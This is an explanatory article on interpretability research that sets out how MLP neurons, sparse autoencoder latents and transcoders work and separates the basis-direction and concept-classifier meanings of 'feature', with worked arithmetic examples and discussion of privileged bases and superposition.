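# What counts as a feature in a neural network: neurons, sparse autoencoder latents and the two meanings of the word

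## Hidden layers, neurons and sparse autoencoders

A neural network is a program that turns an input into an output through many simple arithmetic steps, using numerical weights learned from examples rather than set by a programmer. Interpretability researchers try to work out what a trained network computes along the way, and to do this they have to divide its internal state into parts small enough to study. They usually call such a part a "feature", which can mean either a basis direction of the internal state or a detector of something a human can name. The parts they have studied most are the network's own neurons and the latents of sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that researchers later train on the first network's internal state. Neurons and latents are both units, meaning single coordinates of a hidden layer.

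### A hidden layer as a vector

Each layer of a neural network takes a list of numbers from the layer before it and computes a new list. The numbers in the new list are the layer's activations, and a list of *d* activations is a vector in a *d*-dimensional space. The layers between the input and the output are hidden layers, and the space of vectors a hidden layer can produce is its hidden space.

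The standard basis of that space is the set of axes (1, 0, …, 0), (0, 1, …, 0) and so on, one for each coordinate. A direction is a vector considered without its length, and every direction is a linear combination of axes. In a layer with two coordinates, the direction at 45 degrees is 0.71 times the first axis plus 0.71 times the second. Each unit's direction is its own axis, so almost all directions, including this one, belong to no unit. The dot product of two vectors is found by multiplying them coordinate by coordinate and adding the results. The dot product of an activation vector with a vector of length 1 gives how far the activation extends in that vector's direction. For an axis, this is the corresponding coordinate.

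Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors. It is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, and it equals 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

In a convolutional network, the classic design for image recognition, researchers usually treat each channel as one neuron. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the image or the previous layer's output and computes one number at each position. The numbers from one filter form a map called a channel, so a layer with 256 filters produces a vector of 256 numbers at every position. The whole channel counts as one neuron because the same weights compute its value at every position. When researchers need one number per image, they take the maximum or the average of the channel's map.

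### The MLP inside a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector for each token position, the residual stream. Each layer holds two blocks: an attention block, which brings in information from other positions, and a multilayer perceptron or MLP, which works on one position at a time. Both blocks read from the residual stream and add their output to it. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write the stream after layer *i* as a running sum,

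$$r^{(i)} = r^{(i-1)} + a^{(i)} + m^{(i)}$$

where $a^{(i)}$ is the attention output and $m^{(i)}$ the MLP output.

A plain MLP takes in a vector $x$, the residual stream after the attention block has added its part and a normalisation step has rescaled the result. Leaving out constant offsets, it computes

$$h = \phi(W_{\text{in}}\,x), \qquad m = W_{\text{out}}\,h.$$

The function $\phi$ is a nonlinearity that acts on each coordinate separately. The simplest is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. GELU and Swish are smoother versions that can output slightly negative values.

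Newer models mostly use a gated MLP, with three weight matrices instead of two:

$$h = \phi(W_{\text{gate}}\,x) \odot (W_{\text{up}}\,x), \qquad m = W_{\text{down}}\,h.$$

The sign $\odot$ means coordinate-by-coordinate multiplication. In *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, Shazeer (2020) tried several gated designs and cut the neurons per layer from 3,072 to 2,048 so that the third matrix would not make the model larger. The gated versions predicted held-out text better than the plain ones, but Shazeer did not explain why. The open model families Gemma, Llama and Qwen all use gated MLPs.

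Each token position has three hidden spaces, which are easy to mix up. The vector $h$ holds the MLP activations, and its coordinates are the neurons. The vector $m$ is the MLP output. The residual stream is the sum to which the MLP adds $m$. In Google's Gemma 3 4B, each layer has 10,240 neurons, while the MLP output and the residual stream have 2,560 coordinates each (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026, *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*).

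Each coordinate of the MLP output is a weighted sum over all 10,240 neurons, not a single neuron. It also lacks the coordinate-by-coordinate nonlinearity that makes the axes of $h$ a privileged basis. The difference matters because, according to Arora and colleagues, earlier work comparing neurons with latents used the MLP output as its neuron baseline.

### Three vectors for one neuron

A neuron in a plain MLP comes with three different vectors. Suppose that the residual stream has two coordinates and the MLP has four neurons with ReLU. The second neuron might have:

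- the axis (0, 1, 0, 0) in the space of MLP activations;
- the input weights (1, −1), a row of $W_{\text{in}}$;
- the output weights (0.5, 2), a column of $W_{\text{out}}$.

If the MLP's input is (3, 1), its dot product with the input weights is 3 − 1 = 2, which ReLU leaves unchanged. The neuron's activation is 2, so it adds 2 times the axis to $h$. It contributes 2 × (0.5, 2) = (1, 4) to the MLP output, and the other three neurons add their own contributions. Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, write the whole MLP output as the sum of every neuron's output vector multiplied by that neuron's activation.

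"The direction of a neuron" can refer to any of the three. The axis has four coordinates and the weight vectors have two, so the cosine between the axis and either weight vector is undefined. The input and output weights share a space, so researchers can compare them. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, call it enrichment when a neuron writes roughly the direction it detected, and depletion when it writes the opposite. A gated neuron has two input weight vectors, a row of $W_{\text{gate}}$ and a row of $W_{\text{up}}$, which complicates the comparison.

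### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network with one hidden layer. Researchers run a model on a large body of text, record the activation vectors at one chosen place, and train the SAE to rebuild each vector from a few parts. The hidden units of the SAE are its latents. With $x$ now standing for the recorded vector, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, give the basic form as

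$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}.$$

The first equation is the encoder. It subtracts an offset, takes the dot product of the result with each latent's encoder vector (a row of $W_{\text{enc}}$), adds a constant and sets negative values to zero. The output is $z$, the list of latent activations. The second equation is the decoder. It multiplies each latent's activation by that latent's decoder vector (a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$) and adds everything up to get $\hat{x}$, the rebuilt vector. The decoder vectors form the dictionary.

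A dictionary usually has many more vectors than the hidden space has dimensions. Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million latents on the residual stream of GPT-4. A network that wide could rebuild its input without separating anything, as Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, explain, so the training loss includes a penalty on activity:

$$L = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1.$$

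The first term is the squared error of the reconstructed vector. The second is the sum of the absolute latent activations, times a constant $\lambda$ that the researcher sets. A higher $\lambda$ leaves fewer latents active and makes the reconstruction worse. Because the penalty grows with the size of each activation, it also pushes all of them towards zero, including those needed for the reconstruction.

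The top-k rule avoids this. After the encoder's dot products, it keeps the *k* largest latents and sets the others to zero. The loss no longer includes the penalty, and the researcher chooses the number of active latents directly. Another common variant, JumpReLU, gives each latent its own learned threshold and sets any value below it to zero.

None of these losses measures whether a human can understand a latent. Gao and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a dictionary of unlimited size has a vector for every possible activation. This dictionary would be useless, even though it would reconstruct each activation perfectly with a single active latent.

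### A dictionary for two neurons

A layer with two neurons is enough to show the advantage of a dictionary. Suppose the activation is (2, 2). In the neuron basis, describing it takes two active neurons, each with value 2. A dictionary could instead contain three vectors of length 1, at 0, 45 and 90 degrees: (1, 0), (0.71, 0.71) and (0, 1). Then one active latent is enough, because 2.83 times the 45-degree vector is (2, 2). The penalty is also lower, at 2.83λ compared with 4λ for using the two latents on the axes.

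The encoder still has to produce the short description. If the encoder vectors equal the decoder vectors and all the constants are zero, the dot products with (2, 2) are 2, 2.83 and 2. All three are positive, so ReLU alone leaves all three latents active. A top-k rule with *k* = 1 keeps only the middle latent, from which the decoder rebuilds (2, 2) exactly, apart from rounding.

The dictionary does less well on the activation (3, 1). The dot products are 3, 2.83 and 1, so the rule keeps only the latent at 0 degrees and returns (3, 0), with a squared error of 1. The dictionary makes descriptions shorter, but it needs a longer list of units and often introduces some error. The arithmetic works whether or not the 45-degree direction represents anything in the input.

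### Transcoders

A transcoder has the same parts as an SAE but a different training target. An SAE receives a vector and rebuilds that same vector. A transcoder receives the input of an MLP and has to predict the MLP's output. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, train it with the loss

$$L = \|\text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x)\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

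where $\text{TC}(x)$ is the transcoder's output. In their version the transcoder is itself a plain ReLU MLP, only much wider than the original and with few units active at a time.

The encoder vector of a transcoder latent lies in the same space as a neuron's input weights, and its decoder vector lies in the same space as a neuron's output weights, so researchers can compare a latent with a neuron on both the input and output sides. With an SAE, the possible comparisons depend on which activations it was trained on. The SAEs that Ye and colleagues test were trained on the MLP output, so both vectors of each latent lie in the same space as a neuron's output weights.

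### Top-k neurons and the two signs

Neurons and latents differ in how many are active at once. One of the Gemma 3 4B transcoders that Shabalin and Piotrowski examine has about 262,000 latents in a layer, of which about 47 are active on an average token. Nearly all of the layer's 10,240 neurons are nonzero, because GELU rarely outputs exactly zero. To compare the two at equal sparsity, researchers apply the top-k rule to the neurons too. They keep the *k* strongest, set the rest to zero and pass the result through $W_{\text{down}}$. Ye and colleagues mostly use *k* = 10, and Shabalin and Piotrowski use 32, 64 and 128.

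A fixed cutoff would work badly here because in Qwen 3 the activation required for a neuron to reach the top *k* grows about tenfold from the early layers to the late ones. Definitions of "strongest" also differ. Ye and colleagues define their rule as keeping the largest activations, which, read literally, discards strongly negative ones. Shabalin and Piotrowski keep these because they rank by absolute value.

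A ReLU neuron never has a negative activation, but a gated neuron often does. A gated neuron's activation is $\phi(g)\,u$, where $g$ is the dot product of the input with the neuron's gate weights and $u$ is the dot product with its up weights. $\phi(g)$ is close to $g$ when $g$ is large and positive, and close to zero when $g$ is very negative. Since $u$ can have either sign, a strong activation can be positive or negative. Gerstner and Schütze point out that the neuron adds its output vector to the residual stream when the activation is positive and subtracts it when the activation is negative.

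The two signs also go with different inputs. For large positive $g$ the activation is roughly the product $gu$, and

$$gu = \tfrac{1}{4}\left[(u+g)^2 - (u-g)^2\right].$$

Here $u+g$ is the dot product of the input with the sum of the up and gate weight vectors, and $u-g$ is the dot product of the input with their difference (up minus gate). The activation can be strongly positive only if the input extends far along the sum, and strongly negative only if it extends far along the difference. Shabalin and Piotrowski derive the same two directions from the gradient of the activation, for inputs where $g$ and $u$ are similar in size, and call them the neuron's effective encoders.

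They also report that the sum and the difference of the gate and up weight vectors are nearly at right angles, and attribute this to the gate and up vectors themselves being nearly at right angles. That explanation is incomplete, because the dot product of the sum and the difference equals the difference between the squared lengths of the gate and up vectors. The result therefore depends on those lengths being similar.

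On this basis they count every gated neuron as two units. One uses the sum as its encoder and the neuron's output weights as its decoder, and the other uses the difference as its encoder and the negated output weights as its decoder. A layer of Gemma 3 4B then has 20,480 units, at most half of which can be active on any token. An example in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) makes the split look natural. One neuron has activations of about +2.7 on code with comparison operators and on text about positive and negative signs, but −4.53 on a sentence that begins "Still, it wasn't until 1817" and −3.49 on the phrase "for many years".

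### Classifiers, precision and recall

A classifier is a function that predicts whether an input has some property, returning yes or no. Its precision is the share of its yes answers that are correct, and its recall is the share of inputs with the property for which it returns yes.

Any unit becomes a classifier once someone sets a threshold and counts activations above it as a yes. A written explanation of a unit can also serve as a classifier, one that predicts when the unit fires. Gao and colleagues cite a unit that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". An automatic method gave a high score to an explanation that covered every "stop". If a text contains the word 100 times and the unit fires only on 10 of those, the explanation has a recall of 100 per cent and a precision of 10 per cent.

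## Two meanings of "feature": a basis direction and a human-interpretable classifier

When researchers write that a network has a "feature" for Arabic text, they may mean an axis of a hidden layer, which exists even if nobody can explain it. Or they may mean a property of the text, which a reader can check without examining the network. Many papers use the word for both, sometimes in the same sentence.

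### The two definitions

Suppose a layer maps each input $x$ to an activation vector $h(x)$ in a $d$-dimensional space. In a language model, $x$ is a token together with the text before it. A basis of the space is a set of $d$ vectors $b_1, \dots, b_d$ such that every vector in the space can be written as a weighted sum of them in exactly one way.

In the basis sense, a feature is one of the basis vectors $b_i$. A layer with $d$ dimensions has $d$ of them, regardless of what the network has learned or whether anyone understands it. Every nonzero vector belongs to some basis, so the definition only identifies particular vectors once someone has chosen a basis. Researchers usually choose the standard basis, in which each vector is the axis of one unit.

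In the concept sense, a feature is a concept classifier, a function $c(x)$ that equals 1 when the input has a property a human can name and 0 when it doesn't. For example, the property could be that a token is part of an Arabic word. The function exists whether or not any axis of any network computes it.

A vector cannot be identical to a function of the input, but thresholding the unit's activation gives a yes-or-no function that can be compared with $c(x)$. If the two agree on every input, the axis is a feature in both senses. They rarely agree perfectly, so the researcher also has to decide how much disagreement to accept, on which texts and at which threshold.

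Research methods divide along similar lines. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) contrasts reverse engineering with concept-based interpretability. Reverse engineers split a network into components and then look for each one's role, which can leave them with components that nobody can describe. Concept-based researchers start from a list of concepts and look for matching components, but there may be no single component that tracks a given concept.

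### Four objects under both definitions

The table below includes a linear probe, which is a classifier that researchers train on a network's activations, using examples that people have labelled for one concept. It takes the dot product of the activation vector with a learned weight vector, adds a constant and returns yes if the result is positive.

| Object | Feature in the basis sense? | Feature in the concept sense? |
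|---|---|---|
| Channel of a convolutional network | Yes. It is one axis of the vector that the layer produces at each image position. | Only if its activation tracks a property that a human can name. |
| MLP neuron | Yes. It is one axis of the MLP activations. | Only if its activation tracks such a property. |
| SAE latent | Yes in the SAE's hidden layer, no in the model's own space. | Only if its activation tracks such a property. |
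| Trained linear probe | Usually no. Its weight vector mixes many axes. | Yes by design, since someone chose the concept beforehand. Its accuracy is a separate matter. |

The architecture alone determines the basis column. Filling in the concept column requires data, including new data for each neuron, channel or latent.

### The two spaces of a latent

An SAE latent is an axis of the SAE's hidden layer, so it is a basis vector in that layer, like any neuron in its own layer. In the model's activation space, the latent has a decoder vector, and the decoder vectors usually outnumber the dimensions. Such a set is overcomplete and cannot be a basis, because it allows more than one description of the same vector. With the dictionary of three vectors at 0, 45 and 90 degrees, the activation (2, 2) is 2.83 times the 45-degree vector. It is also the sum of the other two vectors, each multiplied by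 2, or the sum of those two vectors and 1.41 times the 45-degree vector. The encoder outputs one of these descriptions. Sharkey and colleagues use the common phrase "overcomplete basis", which is a contradiction if "basis" has its ordinary mathematical meaning.

Both meanings of "feature" also apply to MLP neurons. In a layer of Gemma 3 4B, the neurons' output weight vectors outnumber the dimensions of the residual stream four to one. The decoder vectors of the transcoder with 262,000 latents outnumber them about a hundred to one.

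The main difference between latents and neurons is where their axes come from. A neuron's axis is part of the model, which computes the neuron's value every time it runs, whereas a latent's axis comes from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that researchers added afterwards. A different sparse autoencoder would give different axes for the same activations.

A latent can also be interpreted differently depending on whether we look at what its encoder detects or what its decoder writes. For instance, one latent in an SAE for a one-layer language model is active on the word "the", especially in writing about materials science, and its decoder vector raises the probability that the next word is "magnetic", "coupling" or "scattering".

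Someone who reads the activating texts might label this latent "'the' in materials science", while someone who looks at its effect might choose "a materials science term comes next". These labels describe two different concept classifiers, and a latent can match one better than the other. For example, if a materials science paper continues with "the authors", only the first label is correct.

### Three candidate definitions from 2022

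Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, considered three working definitions of "feature" and found a difficulty in each.

The broadest definition of a feature includes any function of the input. One objection is that this includes too much. "Cat" and "car" look like features, but cat + car and cat − car are also functions of the input, and they look like mixtures of features. The algebra alone does not support this objection, because cat can also be written as a mixture of the other two. If $s$ = cat + car and $d$ = cat − car, then cat = $(s + d)/2$.

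Sparsity can distinguish the cat and car functions from their sum and difference. If cats and cars each appear in 1 per cent of images, independently of each other, the cat function is nonzero in 1 per cent of images, while the sum and the difference are each nonzero in about 2 per cent. So the best defence of the broad definition is to add a rule that prefers rarely active functions, although that rule, more than the definition, then determines which functions count as features.

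Under a narrower definition, the concept sense, a feature is the presence of a human-understandable concept in the input. Elhage and colleagues object that a network might detect something real that nobody understands yet, such as a chemical structure discovered by AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. A defender can reply that people learn new concepts, so the definition could include anything a person could come to name after study. That would cover the chemical structure, but nobody could ever conclude that a unit has no concept, since someone might name one later.

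Their preferred candidate definition is that a feature is a property of the input to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. Curves qualify because sufficiently capable vision models consistently develop neurons that detect them. Where a small model has one neuron that responds to several properties, they hope a larger model would have a neuron for each. The definition joins the two senses of the word by assuming that, in a large enough network, every such property gets its own axis.

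They admit that this is "slightly circular", since it explains what neurons represent by pointing to other neurons, and they do not insist on it. Researchers can at least test it in part by training larger and larger networks and recording which properties get their own neuron. But the list of properties might never settle, because a bigger network could have neurons for single breeds instead of one for dogs. That process could end in the extreme dictionary that Gao and colleagues describe, which has a vector for every possible activation.

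Elsewhere in the same paper, Elhage and colleagues keep the property and the direction apart. Each feature has a value $x_i$ for a given input and a direction $W_i$ that represents it, and the activation vector is the sum

$$x_1 W_1 + x_2 W_2 + \dots$$

They expect the values to be nonlinear functions of the input. Only the step from the values to the activation vector is linear. Writers lose this distinction when they shorten "a direction represents the feature" to "the feature is a direction".

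### Later definitions

A short definition that combines the two meanings is now common. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) defines features as "directions in activation space corresponding to interpretable concepts", which excludes axes that nobody can interpret and concepts that no direction represents. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Antibody Language Models Using SAEs* (2025) instead uses "feature" for the human-interpretable properties that the activations encode, which is close to the sense of a feature as a concept.

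Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, define a feature more strictly, as a geometric structure in activation space that predicts the presence or expression of a concept and is also causally relevant to it. A researcher who follows this definition has to change a structure's activation and observe the model's behaviour before calling the structure a feature. It is unclear whether an axis that tracks a concept nobody can describe would count, because Barez and colleagues allow for concepts that have no natural human description but also write that "feature" covers representations of human-interpretable concepts.

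Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, list four things that researchers call features:

- individual neurons;
- linear directions along which the activations vary with some property of interest;
- dictionary elements, meaning the axes of an SAE's hidden layer, which they describe as the dominant current usage;
- circuit components, the nodes of a small subnetwork that helps to cause a behaviour.

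Neurons, dictionary elements, linear directions and circuit components are all internal parts that a researcher can intervene on, but they count as features for different reasons. Neurons and dictionary elements count because they are axes. A linear direction counts only if it tracks a property, and a circuit component only if it affects behaviour.

Joshi and colleagues attribute the variety of meanings to genuine disagreement about the right level of analysis. They argue that results become hard to compare when one word stands for different quantities. A careful paper can make its own usage clear, and the field has arguably got on well enough without agreement. Sharkey and colleagues grant that satisfying formal definitions are hard to find and add that even confused concepts can be useful in practice. These points are fair for work within a single paper, but they help less when someone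 compares feature counts across papers.

For their purposes, Joshi and colleagues define a feature as a subspace of the representation space, such as a line or a plane through the origin. Calling a subspace a feature in this sense doesn't imply anything about what it detects or does. They treat its meaning as an empirical question that needs further evidence. The definition covers multi-dimensional features as well as single directions. It is also extremely permissive, since a space of two or more dimensions has infinitely many subspaces.

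### The strong feature hypothesis

An essay by an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, Smith (2024), *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong*, avoids the ambiguity with two words. An "atom" is a direction in a network's representation space, and a "feature" is the property or other abstract object that the atom stands for. With this vocabulary, Smith separates claims that researchers often run together:

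- The weak linear representation hypothesis is that networks represent some or many features as atoms.
- The strong linear representation hypothesis is that they represent all or nearly all features this way.
- The monosemanticity assumption is that every atom stands for something a human can understand in isolation.

The strong linear hypothesis and the monosemanticity assumption are independent, because a network could compute entirely with atoms that make no sense to people. Together they form the strong feature hypothesis. If it is true, a large enough catalogue of atoms and their meanings completely describes the model.

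Smith considers the weak hypothesis well supported but thinks its successes are little evidence for the strong one. One counterexample is a variable that counts the repetitions of a loop in a computer program. Its job is simple, but it corresponds to nothing in the program's input or output. If a network had an atom for such a counter, a researcher reading the texts that activate it might see no pattern and judge it uninterpretable, although anyone who knew the procedure could explain it in a sentence.

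A larger dictionary is not always better. Suppose a model represents coloured shapes with three atoms for colours and three for shapes. A wide dictionary may instead learn an atom for each of the nine combinations. The SAE's penalty on activity favours this, just as it favoured the 45-degree vector over the two axes, because a single latent for "red square" incurs a smaller penalty than one for "red" plus one for "square". Whether six or nine is the right number depends on what the model computes with. The concept sense cannot settle this, because a human can name all fifteen properties.

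A network may not need an atom for everything it knows. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, Smith distinguishes explicit representation, where some part of a system stands for a thing, from tacit representation, where the system behaves appropriately without such a part. The chess program AlphaZero, for example, chooses its moves partly by searching through possible continuations. If it prefers a move because a 200-move search gave that move a better expected result, there may be no component that represents the reason. This matters for the proposal to make a model safe by listing all its features and checking each one, because a model could pursue a goal without having an atom for it, and the list would then omit that goal.

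The best reply is that SAE research doesn't need the strong hypothesis. It needs many important properties to have atoms, and Smith accepts that they do. Someone who wants to show that a model represents something dangerous has to find only one atom. The chess example is also limited evidence about language models, because AlphaZero runs its search as a separate procedure around the network, and Smith would be fairly surprised to find a literal tree search in a language model's weights. The loop counter example is evidence against only the monosemanticity assumption, since the network still has a direction for the counter.

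Smith anticipates part of this reply and argues that a method can depend on a hypothesis that nobody openly defends. Ranking atoms by how well people can explain the texts that activate them makes sense only if good atoms can be explained from such texts. That point holds despite the reply, and it applies to much of the evidence on neurons and latents. Sharkey and colleagues cite work that found the strong linear hypothesis false for some models.

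### Features as computational primitives

Other definitions refer to neither axes nor human concepts. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, Bereska and Gavves (2024) define features as the fundamental units of a network's representations, which can't be broken down into simpler independent factors. They deliberately leave out human understanding, partly because of adversarial examples, which are images with changes too small for a person to notice that still fool a network. Some researchers take these as evidence that networks rely on patterns that mean nothing to people. The definition treats a network like compiled software, with features as the variables of the original program that researchers try to recover.

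However, there may be no single original program. The model's behaviour on coloured shapes fits a program with one variable for colour and one for shape, a program with nine separate cases, or even a table that lists the output for every input.

Whether a feature is irreducible depends on the data, so irreducibility alone cannot settle what counts as a feature. Colour and shape are independent factors if every colour occurs equally often with every shape. But if all red things in the data are squares, all blue things are circles and all green things are triangles, colour and shape cannot be separated, and the combination of the two becomes the irreducible feature.

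Even small networks have proved hard to describe definitively. One well-studied transformer does modular addition, in which numbers wrap round after a fixed maximum, as hours do on a clock. Researchers first described its MLP as multiplying sines and cosines. Researchers later proposed that it takes the difference of two approximate squares, and then found that it approximates an integral.

A defender of primitives can answer that rival programs often make different predictions. If green triangles never appeared in training, a model with separate variables for colour and shape could still handle them, while a model that stored a case for each combination it had seen could not. An experimenter can also change only the colour inside the network and see whether the output changes to match.

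If no experiment can distinguish two descriptions, either may be good enough for the purpose. For example, software testers often divide inputs into classes that should behave alike and then test each class, and a description with nine cases works well for them. This is a good defence of the method, but it doesn't justify using the word "feature" at the start of an investigation. In this sense, "feature" means a finding about an algorithm, and neither an axis nor a human label can establish such a finding.

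### Claims that change truth value

In the basis sense, "SAEs find features" is true of every SAE, including one trained on random numbers, because any hidden layer has axes. In the concept sense, it is a claim about data that can be true of some latents and not others. Joshi and colleagues note that SAE training supports only the conclusion that a sparse set of vectors reconstructs the training activations well. It does not show that this set is the only one or that it matches a set of concepts. An automatic explanation of a latent adds evidence if it predicts when the latent is active on new text. But such explanations can score highly even on random structure, so a high score should be compared with a random baseline.

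The number of features in a model depends on which meaning of "feature" is used. In the basis sense, Gemma 3 4B's residual stream has 2,560 features, one for each dimension. An SAE has as many features as it has latents, and researchers choose that number. Gao and colleagues chose 16 million for GPT-4, which is a setting of their SAE, not a measurement of GPT-4. In the concept sense, the total depends on how finely someone divides the world. For example, dogs could count as one feature, or each breed could count separately.

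*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that neurons can store exponentially many features under the linear representation hypothesis. The proof relies on large sets of nearly orthogonal directions, so the result doesn't hold for features in the basis sense, where $d$ neurons have only $d$ axes. It establishes a layer's capacity, and a trained model may use far less.

"This feature is uninterpretable" can be true if "feature" means a neuron or a latent. If it means a human-interpretable concept, the sentence contradicts itself, because a property that no human can name doesn't count as a feature. Two researchers could therefore agree on every fact about a unit and still disagree about whether the sentence is true. Bereska and Gavves want a definition under which the sentence makes sense. Likewise, "sixty per cent of the features are interpretable" is informative if the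 features are latents, but in the concept sense the figure is always 100 per cent.

The shift between senses is especially easy to miss when a feature has a nickname. "The coffee feature" names a unit after a concept, as if someone had already shown that the two match. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) points out that people may be able to label a feature even though it corresponds to no concept they use in their own reasoning. The label may also fail to describe the feature's role in the computation.

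### A clean detector that is a poor classifier

A unit can differ greatly from the concept it is named after. Suppose a concept occurs 10,000 times in a text of one million tokens. A unit fires on 1,000 tokens, and 900 of these are instances of the concept.

| | Concept present | Concept absent |
|---|---|---|
| Unit fires | 900 | 100 |
| Unit does not fire | 9,100 | 989,900 |

The precision is 900 out of 1,000, or 90 per cent, and the recall is 900 out of 10,000, or 9 per cent. A researcher who reads 20 of the tokens on which the unit fires will find the concept in about 18 of them and may reasonably call the unit a clean detector. The researcher never sees the 9,100 missed instances, because the unit is inactive on them. As a classifier for the whole text, the unit misses about ten instances for every one it finds.

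Accuracy would also hide this. The unit classifies 990,800 tokens correctly, or 99.08 per cent, but a classifier that always answers no would be right on 99 per cent.

Precision and recall swap if the researcher instead asks how well the concept predicts the unit. An explanation that names the concept predicts that the unit will fire on all 10,000 instances, but the unit fires on only 900 of them, so precision is 9 per cent. Those 900 make up most of the unit's 1,000 firings, so recall is 90 per cent. A reported "90 per cent" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether the unit was used to predict the concept or the concept to predict the unit.

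Lowering the threshold may help if the unit is a neuron with GELU, which is rarely at exactly zero. The neuron may have small positive values on many of the missed instances, and a lower threshold would then catch some of them but also cause more false alarms. If the unit is an SAE latent and "fires" means any value above zero, the latent is zero on all the missed instances, so no threshold can separate them from the 989,900 tokens without the concept.

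The low recall may also come from a badly chosen label. If the 900 instances are all the cases of the concept in legal documents, the unit has a recall of 100 per cent for the narrower concept "this property in a legal document", with the same precision as before. Since people usually choose the label after looking at the activations, they can often find a narrower description that fits better, but the unit is then a good classifier for a different concept from the one they set out to find.

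The broad concept might still be recoverable from several units together. Suppose ten units each fire on 1,000 tokens, 900 of them correctly, and no two units fire on the same token. A classifier that answers yes whenever any of the ten fires has 90 per cent precision and 90 per cent recall. The layer then contains nearly all the information needed to detect the concept, although each of its ten best units misses 91 per cent of the instances.

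## Why the axes of a layer might or might not carry meaning

Ten units can together represent a concept even if no single one of them corresponds to it. Whether single units are worth studying therefore depends on whether something pushes the network to align properties of the input with the axes of its layers. In some hidden spaces, nothing in the architecture does this, and we can see why with a little algebra.

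### The rotation argument

Suppose one part of a network produces a vector $x$ and the next part multiplies it by a weight matrix $W$, with no nonlinearity in between. Take any invertible matrix $M$. Change the first part's weights so that it produces $Mx$, and replace $W$ with $WM^{-1}$. The next part then computes

$$(WM^{-1})(Mx) = Wx,$$

exactly as before. The network gives the same output for every input, although the coordinates of its hidden vector are now different numbers.

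Suppose $x$ has two coordinates, the first tracking Arabic text and the second tracking numerals. On some input $x$ is (3, 1), and a row (1, 2) of $W$ gives 3 + 2 = 5. Now let $M$ replace the first coordinate with the sum of the two. The vector becomes (4, 1), the row of weights becomes (1, 1) to compensate, and the result is still 5. The first axis used to respond only to Arabic, and now it responds to both Arabic and numerals. The two networks behave identically, so we can't use their behaviour to determine which axes are the right ones.

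Elhage and colleagues make this argument about word embeddings, the vectors a language model looks up for each word before processing it. The name comes from the simplest choice of $M$, a rotation, which turns the axes without changing lengths or angles. The properties survive the change. In the second network, Arabic still moves the vector along (1, 0) and numerals move it along (1, 1). Only the axes are arbitrary, so a researcher has to find directions another way, such as by subtracting the vector for "woman" from the vector for "man" to get a gender direction.

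### Which spaces have a privileged basis

The trick fails if a nonlinearity sits between the two matrices. ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If the same $M$ is applied first, the input to ReLU becomes (0, −1) and the output is (0, 0), which no later matrix can turn back into (1, 0). The basis is privileged because ReLU acts on each coordinate separately, so its effect depends on which coordinates are used.

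One can still reorder the neurons, or double a ReLU neuron's input weights and halve its output weights, without changing what the network computes. Neither change mixes neurons. In a gated MLP, one can also flip the signs of a neuron's up weights and output weights together, so the sign of its activation is arbitrary.

Only one of the three hidden spaces at a token position in a transformer, the MLP activations, has a privileged basis by this test. The residual stream has no coordinate-by-coordinate nonlinearity between the matrices that write to it and those that read from it. Multiplying every writing matrix (the embedding, the attention outputs and $W_{\text{out}}$) by $M$ and every reading matrix by $M^{-1}$ rotates the stream. The MLP output is one of the terms in the stream, so it rotates too, and its coordinates are just as arbitrary.

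In a real transformer, the normalisation step before each block usually divides the vector by a measure of its length, so $M$ has to preserve lengths, but it can still be any rotation. The argument also covers only what the architecture permits, and training could still make some axes of the residual stream special. Adam, the usual training algorithm, adjusts the step size for each weight separately, so the course of training depends on the axes.

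The hidden layer of an SAE has a privileged basis by design. ReLU or the top-k rule acts on each latent separately, and the sparsity penalty also depends on the axes. Latent activations of (1, 0) have a penalty of λ, but rotating them by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71), which has a penalty of 1.41λ.

A privileged basis doesn't guarantee meaningful axes. Elhage and colleagues treat it as the minimum condition for asking whether a neuron is interpretable. Researchers have tested whether the axes in vision networks are meaningful by rotating the layers.

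### Superposition

One reason why neurons might be hard to interpret even in a privileged basis is that there are too few of them. To study this, Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks on artificial data. Each input is a list of numbers $x_1, \dots, x_n$, where $x_i$ is the strength of property $i$. They call these properties features, and think of each as a neuron in an imaginary larger network with room for everything. Each $x_i$ is zero with probability $S$, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network has to squeeze the list into fewer numbers and then rebuild it:

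$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^T h + b).$$

The column $W_i$ is the direction for property $i$, and the network uses it both to write the property into $h$ and to read it back. The loss is the squared error, weighted by each property's importance.

When a network has to represent five properties of unequal importance in two hidden dimensions, how many it keeps depends on sparsity. When all five properties are always present, the network gives the two most important ones directions at right angles and drops the rest. At 80 per cent sparsity it keeps four, arranged as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 per cent it keeps all five, and their directions form a pentagon. Fitting more directions than there are dimensions in this way is called superposition.

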